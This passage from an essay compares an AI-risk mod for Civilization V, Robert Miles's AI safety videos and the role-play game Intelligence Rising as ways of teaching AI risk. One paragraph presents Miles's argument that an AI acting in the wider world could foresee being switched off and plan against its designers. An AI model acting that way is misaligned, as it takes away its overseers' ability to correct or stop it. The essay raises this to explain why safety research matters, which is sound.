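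Miles also thinks people overestimate how much they have to simplify. Greenberg was astonished that some of Miles's technical videos had close to a million views. Miles wasn't, because he considers AI safety the most interesting topic in the world. Viewer donations and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund pay for his work, so he doesn't depend on advertising. In his view, advertising rewards creators only for the number of people watching. CSER had similar freedom because it was giving the mod away.

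### Playing the mod and watching a video

Players must own Civilization V, install the mod and reach the end of the technology tree to encounter the mod's ideas, while viewers only need to watch the video. A commentator can also pause when the AI risk counter first appears and explain why anyone should worry about it, whereas the mod's fuller explanations are in the Civilopedia.

A player can't learn from the counter, for example, why people couldn't simply switch off a rogue superintelligence. In the interview, Miles explained this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that plays Go far better than any human. AlphaGo's entire world is the board, so its opponents can lose only a game of Go. If it had the wrong goal, its designers could switch it off and change the goal. But when a system operates in the world as a whole, its designers and off switch are part of that world, so it can foresee being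 switched off and plan against it, as it would an opponent's move in Go.

A commentator can also make a more careful claim than a game can. Miles thinks a bad outcome is the default, but he told Greenberg that the case for safety research doesn't depend on this. He said that advanced AI will have an enormous effect, and that nobody has a strong technical argument that current methods will make it a good one. This would answer much of Cook's objection to the mod, because Miles is claiming only that safety is unproven. A game designer has to write a rule for what happens when players neglect safety, and in the mod everybody loses.

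Avin distinguishes between media that leave the audience passive and media that give it an active role. A viewer of the video is passive and never has to decide whether to give up a university for an AI safety lab. Avin wanted people to experience such choices, and also wanted to see what they would choose. A video can't do much for either aim, though it may reach far more people.

Neither format gives people an obvious next step. Miles said many viewers enjoyed his videos and would have liked to do more, but went on with their lives because they saw no opportunity to do so. To change this, he started a community on the chat service Discord, which had about a hundred members at the time of the interview, all of them donors.

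A program there called Stampy collects questions that viewers ask under the videos. Members discuss an answer and vote on it, and Stampy posts it on YouTube once it has enough votes. Votes count for more if they come from members whose own answers have done well. Some members had also started projects together. That is far short of a career in AI safety, but it is closer to Avin's aim of recruiting people than watching the video or downloading the mod. Avin discussed how to get involved in AI safety in an interview with Rock, Paper, Shotgun, but this helped only players who came across the interview.

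### Who heard about the mod, and what did they hear?

The mod got a lot of press for a free modification of a game more than seven years old. Gaming sites covered it, as did The Verge and MIT Technology Review, whose readers may never have played Civilization. A Portuguese version of Iannaccone's Italian article also appeared quickly, on 16 January 2018.

Some of this coverage was thin. Kotaku's *Time to give Gandhi a rest* consisted mainly of the mod's own description, including its warning that a rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity, and the writer's joke that most of their games ended that way anyway. PC Gamer wrote that success depended on governing "humanity's reliance on sentient beings", but the mod's rules are about unsafe research, not sentience.

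Gamers Decide misunderstood the mod more thoroughly. It recommended the mod to players who found the game's computer-controlled opponents too weak, and promised them the feeling of being in a *Terminator* film. CSER had hoped to make the danger seem less like science fiction, but this publicity made it seem more like science fiction. These are only a few short articles, and the longer pieces explained the idea well, but they show that a headline about a superintelligence mod can spread without the argument behind it.

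The number of people who played the mod is unknown. CSER's announcement gives no download figures, and no dated count of the mod's Steam subscribers or the video's views has been found. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2018) covers the period of the release. Its highlights include seventeen papers, three workshops and worldwide media coverage of a report on the malicious use of AI, but not the mod, so the centre apparently didn't regard it as one of its main achievements of those months.

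CSER reported in its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, from late 2018, that its new website had received 53,726 visitors since August 2017 and that its Twitter following had grown from 778 to 5,184 in about two years. The mod may have brought some of these people, but so may the report on malicious AI or the centre's television appearances, and the figures don't show how many came from each.

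### What did players learn?

The mod seems to have had only one organised test on players, with a closed group before its release. The summary of Avin's talk in Civic Tech Field Guide says that the mixed responses showed how difficult it is to make abstract concepts in this area concrete, but also that a video game can convey some of the field's key characteristics. It doesn't say how many people took part, what Avin asked them or which concepts proved difficult.

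The mod's rules suggest that it can teach some ideas about AI risk more easily than others. Civilization players already understand races and scarce resources, so the conflict between speed and safety needs little explanation. The orthogonality thesis is much harder to turn into a rule, because it is only a claim about what is possible. A player can research the technology named after it without understanding the thesis.

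CSER doesn't appear to have published any measurement of what players learned from the mod. For a simple test, it could have asked players the same questions before and after a game, such as whether a more intelligent machine would necessarily have better goals, and compared their answers with those of people who had played the ordinary game. Asking again some months later would have shown whether any change lasted. Without such a test, we know only that the mod got attention, not whether it taught people anything or brought anyone into AI safety.

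### Avin's role-play games

Avin was already working on another kind of game when the mod came out. In July 2017, he and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, tried out a role-play exercise about AI strategy. It grew into Intelligence Rising, a group game run by a facilitator who decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history without mentioning the mod. Avin instead traces Intelligence Rising to his own survey of ways to explore AI futures, first published in January 2019.

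In the early games, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. In a paper for a February 2020 conference, Avin and colleagues reported more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a mostly contented public living partly on a universal basic income, and reports of a human-level AI. Estimates of the chance that this AI was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

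Intelligence Rising has more fixed rules. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team can take two actions it makes up, such as proposing a treaty or bribing a rival's engineers. It also assigns its researchers to projects on a technology tree. Teams can keep their plans secret, and the facilitator resolves everyone's actions at once. In the later version, each team has its own conditions for winning and, as in the mod, everyone can lose at once.

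Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their findings from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies usually raced, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. Players also deceived each other in most games. For instance, a team playing Microsoft might sign a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research caught up, then carry on in secret. When one country was about to deploy a very advanced AI, the country that was behind often used military force to prevent it. Games went better when states cooperated, or when players paused development before reaching human-level AI.

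In Intelligence Rising, more than one team often built such an AI on the final turn. Each team then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone. If two teams each had a 70 per cent chance of success, the world had only a 49 per cent chance. In the mod, the first safe superintelligence ends the game, so a second one poses no risk. But the frequent ties in Intelligence Rising may be partly due to its rules, since all the teams act at the same time.

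Other findings have a similar weakness. Governments usually reacted too slowly in the games, but the designers had written the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The results are best read as experienced designers' ideas about what could go wrong, not as evidence of how often it would.

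### What a facilitator adds

Human players can make a convincing promise and then break it, but the mod's computer-controlled civilizations can't. This matters because so much in this subject depends on whether rivals trust each other. Some evidence also suggests that human opponents make a game more realistic. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which both experts and novices predicted the outcomes of conflicts badly when told to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted predicted the real decisions much more accurately.

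A facilitator can also correct misunderstandings on the spot and allow actions that no designer thought of. After the early games, the facilitator revealed what players had kept secret, and the players discussed what had surprised them and which results they disputed. Someone who finishes the mod alone doesn't have that discussion and may never discover that a rule was included only for convenience.

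Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) believe that the game changed players' minds. Early in a game, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they worried more about catastrophe. Many also seemed to become humbler about planning after other teams ruined their strategies. But these are impressions that the facilitators formed during and just after play. The shift in players' worries is also not surprising, because the technology tree leads towards more dangerous AI. The researchers promised a separate study based on surveys and interviews, which was still forthcoming when their paper appeared in *Futures* in February 2025.

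Facilitated games are also hard to spread. Most of the 43 games had 8 to 12 players, and five at conferences had 20 to 60, or roughly 400 to 750 places over almost four years. One of Miles's more popular videos could reach a thousand times as many people. However, in at least 25 of the games, most players already worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. That audience suits a project meant to prepare decision-makers, but the game had much less opportunity to interest people who had never thought about AI risk, which was one of the mod's main purposes.

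### Can a game about AI safety be both fun and accurate?

In his survey, Avin notes that writers and film-makers need an audience, and warns that there is no reason to expect what entertains people to also be a useful guide to the future. Extremes are especially appealing. Avin borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for the way visions of utopia and disaster draw attention away from everything in between. The warning applies to his own mod, which adds one ending of each kind to Civilization. The role-play that ended with high unemployment and an AI of doubtful safety was closer to the middle ground Avin wanted people to explore.

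Uncertainty also works better in role-play. Rock, Paper, Shotgun's reviewer accepted that an unpredictable catastrophe would spoil a long game of Civilization, but a dice roll can decide the fate of the world in Intelligence Rising. Its games average four to five hours, so a sudden defeat wastes less time, and players can talk about it afterwards.

Even so, its designers had AI advance faster than they expected, partly to make the game more engaging, and told players so at the end of each early game. By 2024 they had found, to their chagrin, that this exaggerated pace was closer to reality than their forecasts.
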